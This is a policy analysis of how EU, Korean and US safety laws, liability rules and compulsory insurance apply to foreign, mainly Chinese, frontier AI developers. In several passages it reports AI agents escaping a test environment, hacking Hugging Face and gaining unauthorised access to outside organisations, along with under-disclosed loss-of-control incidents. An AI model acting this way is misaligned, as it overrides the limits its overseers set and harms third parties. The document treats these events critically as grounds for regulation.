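The duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so almost every commercial chatbot runs on a covered model.

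Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops the model, or commissions it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It can be headquartered anywhere. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Commission's guidelines, lists cloud services, phone apps and uploads to a public repository among the ways to do this. A Chinese company that posts its model's weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, is therefore a provider, as is one that sells subscriptions in Paris.

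The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. On a broad reading, this could cover an unreleased model that writes the code for a chatbot with European subscribers. A laboratory in Hangzhou with no European business could use the same kind of model freely, so the broad reading would slow only companies that sell in Europe. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Act itself exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

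Companies that build on someone else's model usually don't take on the provider's duties. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

### Duties, exemptions and fines

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can try to show that the model is less capable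 than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Freshfields, the Commission considers a model's life to start with its first large training run, so some of this work begins long before release. The Act does not require a licence, so a provider that has done its tests and paperwork can launch without waiting for approval, which keeps the delay short.

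A compute threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, favours developers that train efficiently. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, a model from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the threshold, although V3 was close to the best American models on many tests at the time. Newer Chinese flagships may well exceed 10^25. Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters. The Act contains no such limit, and by the same formula a model of that size would need 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Export controls give Chinese developers another reason to economise on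 compute, so a law that applies the same threshold to everyone may catch American models more often. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed what they can do.

Developers of open models need not write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. According to Freshfields, the licence must allow anyone to use, change and share the model, although it may forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or demands payment from companies with many users, but it may sell optional extras. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so publishing the weights of a frontier model does not reduce its developer's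 duties.

Before launching in Europe, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives regulators a European contact and an early warning, but the provider remains liable for its own fines. Open models are also exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

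Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model, though Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for those offences at 1%. Christoph calculates that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could owe more than €9 billion. A company with a turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million, so a young Chinese laboratory has much less at stake than Google. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

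### Signatures and first questions

To show that it complies, a provider can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed all of it by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply by other means, and Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information.

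Chinese developers also stayed away from a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Zhang counts about 190 signatories, including Meta, and says the only Chinese company among those named was the computer maker Lenovo. Zhang suggests that Chinese developers may fear that promoting open weights in Europe would prompt Beijing to restrict exports of its best models. That is a guess, and the companies may just see little benefit in signing. A code that most American frontier developers follow but no leading Chinese developer has signed does not yet bind every seller equally.

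The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the whole group received copyright questions, but only selected frontier developers received security questions. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so outsiders cannot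 tell how many were Chinese or whether those companies replied.

The publicly known cases involve American companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal questions. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Its exemption for testing before release is an obvious obstacle to applying it. In November the Commission requested more information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

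Uuk also describes an open letter from European policy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market withdrawals and fines. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. Checking those declarations takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030.

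The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they launched before August 2025 comply. Those models will be at least two years old by then, so the extra time has little effect on frontier models.

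### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative only if its annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $700 million), its AI services earn 10 billion won, or it has a million daily users in Korea. These thresholds exempt small foreign start-ups from this requirement, and could also exempt a Chinese laboratory that gives away its model's weights and earns little, even if Korean companies use the model widely.

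The Korean rules on frontier safety begin at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, so they cover fewer models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. No frontier developer would delay a model to avoid a fine that small. The law may still help officials get information, since they can question a representative in Seoul, but it provides little evidence about whether equal safety rules slow a race.

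### Mandatory testing in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of either act. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, all of which Anthropic supported. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, and released a proposal for a federal testing law. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposal went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

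Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

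Amodei's list of requirements does not mention or exempt foreign developers. A compute threshold applies regardless of a developer's nationality, and he compares his system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies Airbus aircraft as well as Boeing's. Such a law could therefore cover a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States. But Americans can also download model weights from servers abroad, which are harder to control than airliners that have to land at American airports. Congress would have to define deployment to include publishing weights that Americans can download, and enforcement would require a person or company that American courts can order to comply.

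The second proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, is weaker. Politico published it in October 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

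Even if its final definitions include them, the need for a court order would favour foreign developers in practice. OpenAI would have to obey at once, because its staff, offices and bank accounts are in the United States. A Chinese laboratory with none of these there could ignore the order unless the court also bound the American companies that host or run its model. The high standard of proof reduces this imbalance, because the government would rarely meet it and so would seldom block American developers either.

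### How level the competition is

A safety law that binds every seller in a market costs a company more if more of its business is there. American frontier developers rely far more on American customers than Chinese developers do, so an American law would cost the American companies more. Supporters of equal rules argue that such rules leave the order of the race unchanged, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in a real market these unequal costs could change it.

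A safety law's effect on the national lead depends more on its rules on internal use than on how it treats foreign sellers. Suppose the United States banned all use of a new model, including internal use, until it had passed three months of tests. The American lead would shrink by three months if the Chinese rival sold nothing in the United States. If the ban covered only sales, the lead in capability would hardly change, but Chinese products would have three months to catch up with the American products already on sale.

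A law that exempts internal use does the least damage to a country's lead, but internal use can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved, and a law with this exemption could miss the next such incident. Duties that take little time, such as securing the test environment and reporting escapes, would avoid much of the conflict between safety and keeping the lead.

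European law is more neutral between the two countries. Europe is not the home market of either country's leading developers, and both can postpone a launch there while they sell at home. American companies probably have more European revenue to lose, so compliance costs them more, but an EU rule can shorten their lead only if they change how they develop models everywhere. European rules therefore do little harm to the American position but also cannot do much to slow the race.

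Market-access rules do not bind the Chinese armed forces or a laboratory that supplies only them. This is a serious gap because people who raise the rival-nation objection fear military and intelligence uses most. But the United States could exempt its own military from a testing law, and the EU already exempts such uses. The law would then bind neither the Chinese nor the American military, though it could still put the United States at a disadvantage because the American government relies on commercial companies whose sales the law might reduce.

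### Models without a seller at the border

Customs officers can stop a car that fails a safety test, but users can download open model weights without a customs check. The AI Act assigns duties even when a user in Berlin downloads a Moonshot model without dealing with the company, but whether anyone can enforce those duties depends on how the model reaches its users.

| Route into the EU | Who counts as the provider | Whom regulators can reach |
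|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company sells access through an app or cloud service | The Chinese company | The company's representative, app stores and payment services |
| It uploads weights without excluding the EU | The Chinese company | Hardly anyone, if it has no assets or representative in Europe |
| It clearly excludes the EU, and another company sells a product there with the model inside | The product's seller | The product's seller |
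| A European company retrains the model with over a third of the original compute | The European company, for its changes | The European company |
| The model stays inside China | Nobody | Nobody |

The law is weakest when a Chinese developer says nothing about European use. A developer that forbids European use can pass the provider's duties to the company that sells the finished product, but one that stays silent remains the provider. Its European business users then have no duty to supply the model's missing safety tests, although they still have duties for the products they build with it. The EU could remove the advantage of staying silent by making companies that sell products built on a model responsible whenever its maker fails to appoint a representative. Large companies would then have a reason to avoid undocumented models, but small ones might struggle to test a system they had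 not trained.

Pressure on business users could matter a lot, because European companies are adopting Chinese models quickly. Zhang reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. Hodge (2026) writes in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about open-source software that relies on Chinese AI without users' knowledge.

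Legislators could also place duties on intermediaries, such as requiring Hugging Face and other repositories to check that a model above the threshold has a representative and safety documents before listing it. Most users would then find only models that meet the conditions, but copies of noncompliant models would still circulate on file-sharing networks and foreign sites. An American version of this rule would face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and developers would argue that it protects published weights too.

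Regulating cloud providers would work better. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people own such equipment, so most users of the largest open models have to rent it or buy access to the model from a company that has it. Barring cloud companies from offering untested frontier models would stop ordinary commercial use of those models. It would be less effective against criminals who rent bare machines under false names, and it would not affect smaller models that run on a laptop.

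App stores control access for consumers. When South Korea's privacy regulator objected to DeepSeek's handling of personal data in February 2025, the company's app disappeared from Korean app stores, returning in April after DeepSeek changed its practices. The episode shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes change its conduct to regain a foreign market, although it concerned privacy and the required changes were less burdensome than months of safety testing. Anyone in Korea could still download DeepSeek's weights while the app was unavailable.

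Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. Such a ban doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It is more powerful if it also covers contractors, because a software supplier may not want to maintain one product for the state and another for everyone else. It has no effect on companies that sell nothing to the government.

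Open weights also help regulators, who can download and test the model without the developer's consent, much as CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The AI Office can therefore check the capabilities of a Chinese open model more easily than those of an unreleased American one. But it cannot learn from the weights how the developer collected its data or secured its laboratory, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

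This limits what a government gains by blocking a dangerous domestic model. If Chinese developers publish the weights of an equally capable model four to eight months later, the block delays public access by only that long. The delay may still be useful. If the danger is cyberattacks, for example, software makers can use the time to repair the flaws such a model would find.

How far Chinese developers comply will depend on what they stand to lose. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, including to large customers, so an order to withdraw would cost it significant revenue. A laboratory that gives away its weights for prestige has no such revenue to protect. European demand is growing for both kinds of supplier, partly because of US government actions. In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, Zhang recalls, and Fable 5 went offline around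 the world. That kind of shutdown can't disable weights on a company's own machines, so European businesses are more reluctant to give them up and European governments are more reluctant to ban them.

Zhang reports that China is considering limiting exports of its frontier models, and notes that a Chinese company running its model on a European cloud might already need to check whether Chinese export law requires a licence. If the best Chinese models were available abroad only as paid services, their developers would again be sellers with customers, contracts and revenue in the markets that regulate them.

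## Liability and compulsory insurance for foreign developers

Safety laws specify what a developer must do before it sells a model, while liability lets the developer choose its own precautions and makes it pay for any harm that follows. A company that expects to pay will compare the likely cost with the profit from an early release, and may decide to keep testing. Liability sets no waiting period, so a careful firm may lose very little time. But the threat of a lawsuit deters only companies that a court can force to pay, and many Chinese developers have few assets outside China.

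### Why paying for harm slows a company down

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judges ask, roughly, whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Strict liability makes even a careful developer pay. American courts apply it to defective products and to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI is also abnormally dangerous, because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever the developer does.

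A developer that has run all the customary tests can probably defeat a negligence claim, even if waiting a year would have been wiser. Under strict liability for dangerous activities, it would still have to pay for any harm its tests did not prevent, so it has a reason to slow down as well as to test. Strict liability is therefore better than negligence at discouraging commercial racing.

Both rules deter less when the harm exceeds the company's assets, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets can release a model now or test it for three more months at a cost of $100 million. The tests would lower the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%.

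| What the company stands to lose | Expected saving from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The full $50 billion | $500 million | Wait |
| Its own $2 billion | $20 million | Release now |
| Its own $2 billion, plus premiums on $20 billion of insurance | $220 million | Wait |
| Nothing, because its assets are out of reach | $0 | Release now |

Waiting pays only if the company and its insurer together have more than $10 billion at stake. The third row also assumes that the insurer knows about the tests and lowers the premium to match. If the premium stays the same, the saving falls back to $20 million and the company releases the model. In a race for a large prize, waiting could cost far more than $100 million. This is why even perfect liability between laboratories leaves a 33% risk of catastrophe in Gan's model.

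### A claim against a Chinese developer

Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory shuts down an Ohio hospital's computers, and the injured patients sue. American courts usually start from the law of the place where the injury happened, so Ohio law would apply to a developer in Hangzhou just as it would to one in San Francisco.

The court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. The Constitution requires a sufficient connection between the defendant and the state. Selling subscriptions to Ohio hospitals would probably be enough, but publishing weights that someone in Ohio downloaded might not be. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court found that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, although the company had sold its machines through an American distributor. Jurisdiction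 is easier to establish for claims under federal law, because a federal court can count the defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction.

Next, the patients must formally deliver the court papers to the developer, which is called service of process. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but does not accept service by post, so the papers go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. The patients avoid this if the developer has an agent in the United States who can accept the papers.

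A developer that ignores the case will probably lose by default, but collecting the money is much harder. The patients can try to collect from the company's bank accounts in the United States and from payments that American app stores or customers owe it. If those are not enough, they must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but a court in Wuhan enforced a California fraud judgment of less than $150,000 in 2017 on the basis of reciprocity, and other Chinese courts have since enforced American judgments too. Chinese courts can refuse if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A judgment for billions against a leading AI company would test that exception much more than the small fraud case did.

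The dispute over Chinese drywall shows what an American court can do without China's help. Homeowners began suing the manufacturer Taishan Gypsum in 2009 over wallboard that gave off corrosive gas. Taishan ignored the first cases, then contested jurisdiction and lost, and in 2014 it failed to appear for an examination of its assets. A federal judge held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part. Taishan returned to court the following year, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The ban worked after judgments alone had failed, but the dispute took a decade. The prospect of paying that much later, if at all, would hardly deter a developer racing to finish within two or three years.

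### Agents, importers and customers who stand in

Legislators can shorten this route by making someone within their jurisdiction answer for the foreign developer. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A foreign developer would have to appoint a U.S. agent to accept court papers before making a system available in the country. The Attorney General would keep a public register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from deploying its systems.

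The agent solves only the problem of serving the developer with a lawsuit. The bill does not require a foreign developer to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, keep money in the country or buy insurance. A separate section covers deployers, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond its power, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The Ohio hospital could therefore owe its patients compensation for a defect in a model it did not build. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would face the same difficulties in China as the patients would.

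The bill treats customers of American developers better than customers of foreign ones. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against a deployer that did not modify or misuse the system. A business that bought from a solvent American company would thus be protected from most claims, while one that ran a Chinese model could face all of them. This would give American developers a selling point in their own market, which counts against the rival-nation objection that liability handicaps domestic firms.

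Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

The bill's strict liability is also weaker than the term suggests, because in most claims about a model's design, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk. That may be very hard for a frontier model whose behaviour even its developer cannot fully explain. Claimants would not need this proof if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

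Hosts and online marketplaces are less certain to be liable. Storing a model's weights is probably not the same as operating the model, and a repository could invoke Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many claims over what others post. Courts have disagreed about whether online marketplaces are liable for physical goods sold by others. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery from a third-party seller, but in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court rejected such liability in a case about a remote control from a Chinese seller. Congress would have to say clearly whether hosts are liable for the AI models they distribute.

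The AI LEAD Act is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee and has five sponsors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Senator Blackburn's office has published a broader bill that repeats the Act's headings, including the one on foreign developers. Support for liability has grown since the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

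The objection about China came up at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Two weeks later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration, usually hostile to AI regulation, had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

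The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under its preamble, courts are to treat AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. The directive differs from the AI LEAD Act in several ways that affect foreign developers.

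| | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general | Individuals, or others who bring or take over their claims |
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, distress, and financial or reputational loss | Death, injury, and damage to property or data, unless the property is exclusively professional or the data are professional |
| Proof of a defect | Usually a reasonable alternative design | Courts can presume a likely defect if complexity makes it too hard to prove |
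| Who stands in for a foreign developer | The deployer | The importer or authorised representative, and sometimes a distributor or online platform |
| Compulsory insurance | No | No |

These stand-ins suit physical goods better than software. Someone has to bring a Chinese toaster into Europe, but a Chinese developer can supply a download directly, without a separate importer. The directive also makes companies that store and dispatch a product liable in some cases, but it defines them by their warehouse services. Only online platforms that let consumers make contracts with traders can be liable, and then only under certain conditions.

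That leaves the authorised representative, whom the AI Act already requires many foreign providers to appoint. The directive's definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer. If courts apply it to representatives under the AI Act, a small consultancy that keeps a Chinese laboratory's paperwork could owe compensation to people injured by the laboratory's models. The consultancy would then have good reason to demand insurance from the laboratory or refuse the work.

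The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excuses a developer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which could protect a frontier laboratory from claims over the most novel dangers. Businesses cannot sue under it for their own losses. They can still sue under national negligence law, but usually have to prove fault and causation themselves.

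The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made that easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over reviving it in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that also covered development and testing, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

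### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, without the safeguards it builds into its public products. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack foreseeable and blames a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety. If the state is right, commercial racing caused harm before any sale.

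The complaint says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had told the state of more than 80 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

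California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business conduct, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It did not bring a product liability claim. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 over the public product ChatGPT does include negligence and strict liability among its ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Older laws can therefore reach both a developer's products and its internal work, although Anthropic still considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

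The penalties could be trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names, so 80 violations would cost $400,000. The total would be much larger if each misleading statement to each user counted as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to obey a court order on its future conduct.

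That order could have the largest effect on the American lead. Complying with an order to isolate tests from the internet and monitor them properly would take some engineering time, and OpenAI says it is already making such changes. An order to stop testing advanced models until the state was satisfied could delay capability research for months. The complaint's claims about unsafe testing could support either order, so the effect on the lead would depend on what the judge ordered.

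If AI agents from a laboratory in Beijing had carried out the same attack, California could have done very little. The laboratory would not have sold anything, so there would have been no American customer to hold liable in its place, and a rule about legal agents for foreign sellers would not have applied. California might have won a default judgment, but a company with no American assets or sales could ignore it. Investigators might also have struggled to identify the laboratory, since OpenAI took almost a week to realise that its own AI agents were responsible, according to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites.

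### Insurance as a condition of sale

Compulsory insurance secures a source of compensation before any harm occurs. A law could bar anyone from selling or hosting a frontier model in the United States unless an insurer with American assets covered the developer. It could also let injured people claim directly from that insurer, so the Ohio patients would not need to go through a Chinese court to collect.

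Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the United States already requires oil tankers and other large ships of any nationality to prove that they can pay for a spill before they use American ports, and claimants can sue the guarantor directly. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees, and shipowners feared that trade would stop. New companies offered guarantees instead, and tankers kept using American ports. Insurers may likewise enter the AI market once a law creates demand, but they had decades of data on oil spills and have almost none on frontier AI. The requirement would also be harder to enforce for AI, because a download is harder to stop than a tanker.

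The cover available today is too small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies, including those of the businesses that suffer the loss, to cover most or all of the AI accidents seen so far. Many of these policies do not mention AI, which leaves insurers with risks they have not priced. Some insurers have started to exclude these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering cover for AI. Armilla, for example, sells policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

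The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. The company in the numerical example would need more than $8 billion of insurance, on top of its own $2 billion, before it had a reason to wait. A government that required that much insurance now might effectively ban frontier sales. The largest American developers might be able to set aside their own money instead, but a younger Chinese laboratory could not, so a rule with the same terms for both could keep the smaller foreign company out.

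American nuclear insurance is one model for raising more money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor site must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the pool can pay roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. Because operators share one another's losses, they have a reason to police one another's safety.

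Six frontier developers would each have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the reactor operators' shared contribution. Even then, the pool would cover only a fraction of the $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues used as one threshold for catastrophe. A liability cap would also bring back the judgment-proof problem for losses above the cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes layers of cover, starting with a mutual insurer that the developers own. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster happens, could bring in funds from outside the insurance industry. If a failure bankrupted the responsible developer, the rest of the AI industry could pay the remaining losses.

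A mutual would also be better placed than an ordinary insurer to judge risk. An outside insurer can check whether a hospital has a doctor review an AI system's diagnoses, but it may be unable to tell whether a new training method is dangerous. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual much like the one an expert suggested to Saeri and colleagues, with members also reviewing one another's incidents. Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but the point about expertise is sound. If Chinese developers joined, however, American laboratories would have to show incident reports to their main foreign rivals, and if Chinese developers stayed out, they would need equivalent cover from insurers who know much less about them. Separate cover is more realistic, and American officials would probably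 insist on it.

### Making small accidents count for large ones

No pool can compensate people for a disaster that destroys the courts, the insurers and the developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for that risk in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. The developer would pay them even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

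Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a $200 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a related $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but the developer could never pay $1 trillion if it happened. A court could make the developer account for that expected loss by adding $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because a 1% chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million.

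The calculation depends on the estimate of a 0.01% chance, and two experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. American law is also an obstacle. The $10 billion award would be 50 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would permit few awards of ten times the compensation or more. Weil would require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay, but California and New York do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Congress would have to change or override such rules.

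Punitive damages would also widen the gap between what plaintiffs could collect from American and Chinese developers. Guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 lets Chinese judges refuse to enforce the part of a foreign award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. In the example, an American developer could have to pay $10.2 billion, while a Chinese developer without American assets or insurance might have to pay at most $200 million, and only if a Chinese court enforced the judgment at all.

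### Who ends up paying

Supporters of liability respond to the objection that it would help rival nations by saying that it depends on where the harm occurs. A developer cannot escape American claims by moving its headquarters, and a Chinese company that wants revenue from rich countries must accept their rules. On this view, liability burdens every seller equally. That holds only if American courts do not let people injured in China sue American developers under stricter American standards, since Chinese competitors would rarely face such claims for the same injuries.

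The argument is right about the law but much weaker about who would pay. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in the United States, so it has a lot to lose there. A laboratory that sells subscriptions through an app store risks its future sales and the earnings the store has not yet paid out, and it can leave if a claim exceeds those. A developer that sells only in China faces Chinese law, which has been fairly lenient so far. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service, required proof of fault and rejected a user's claim over false information. By contrast, American courts can reach nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic own.

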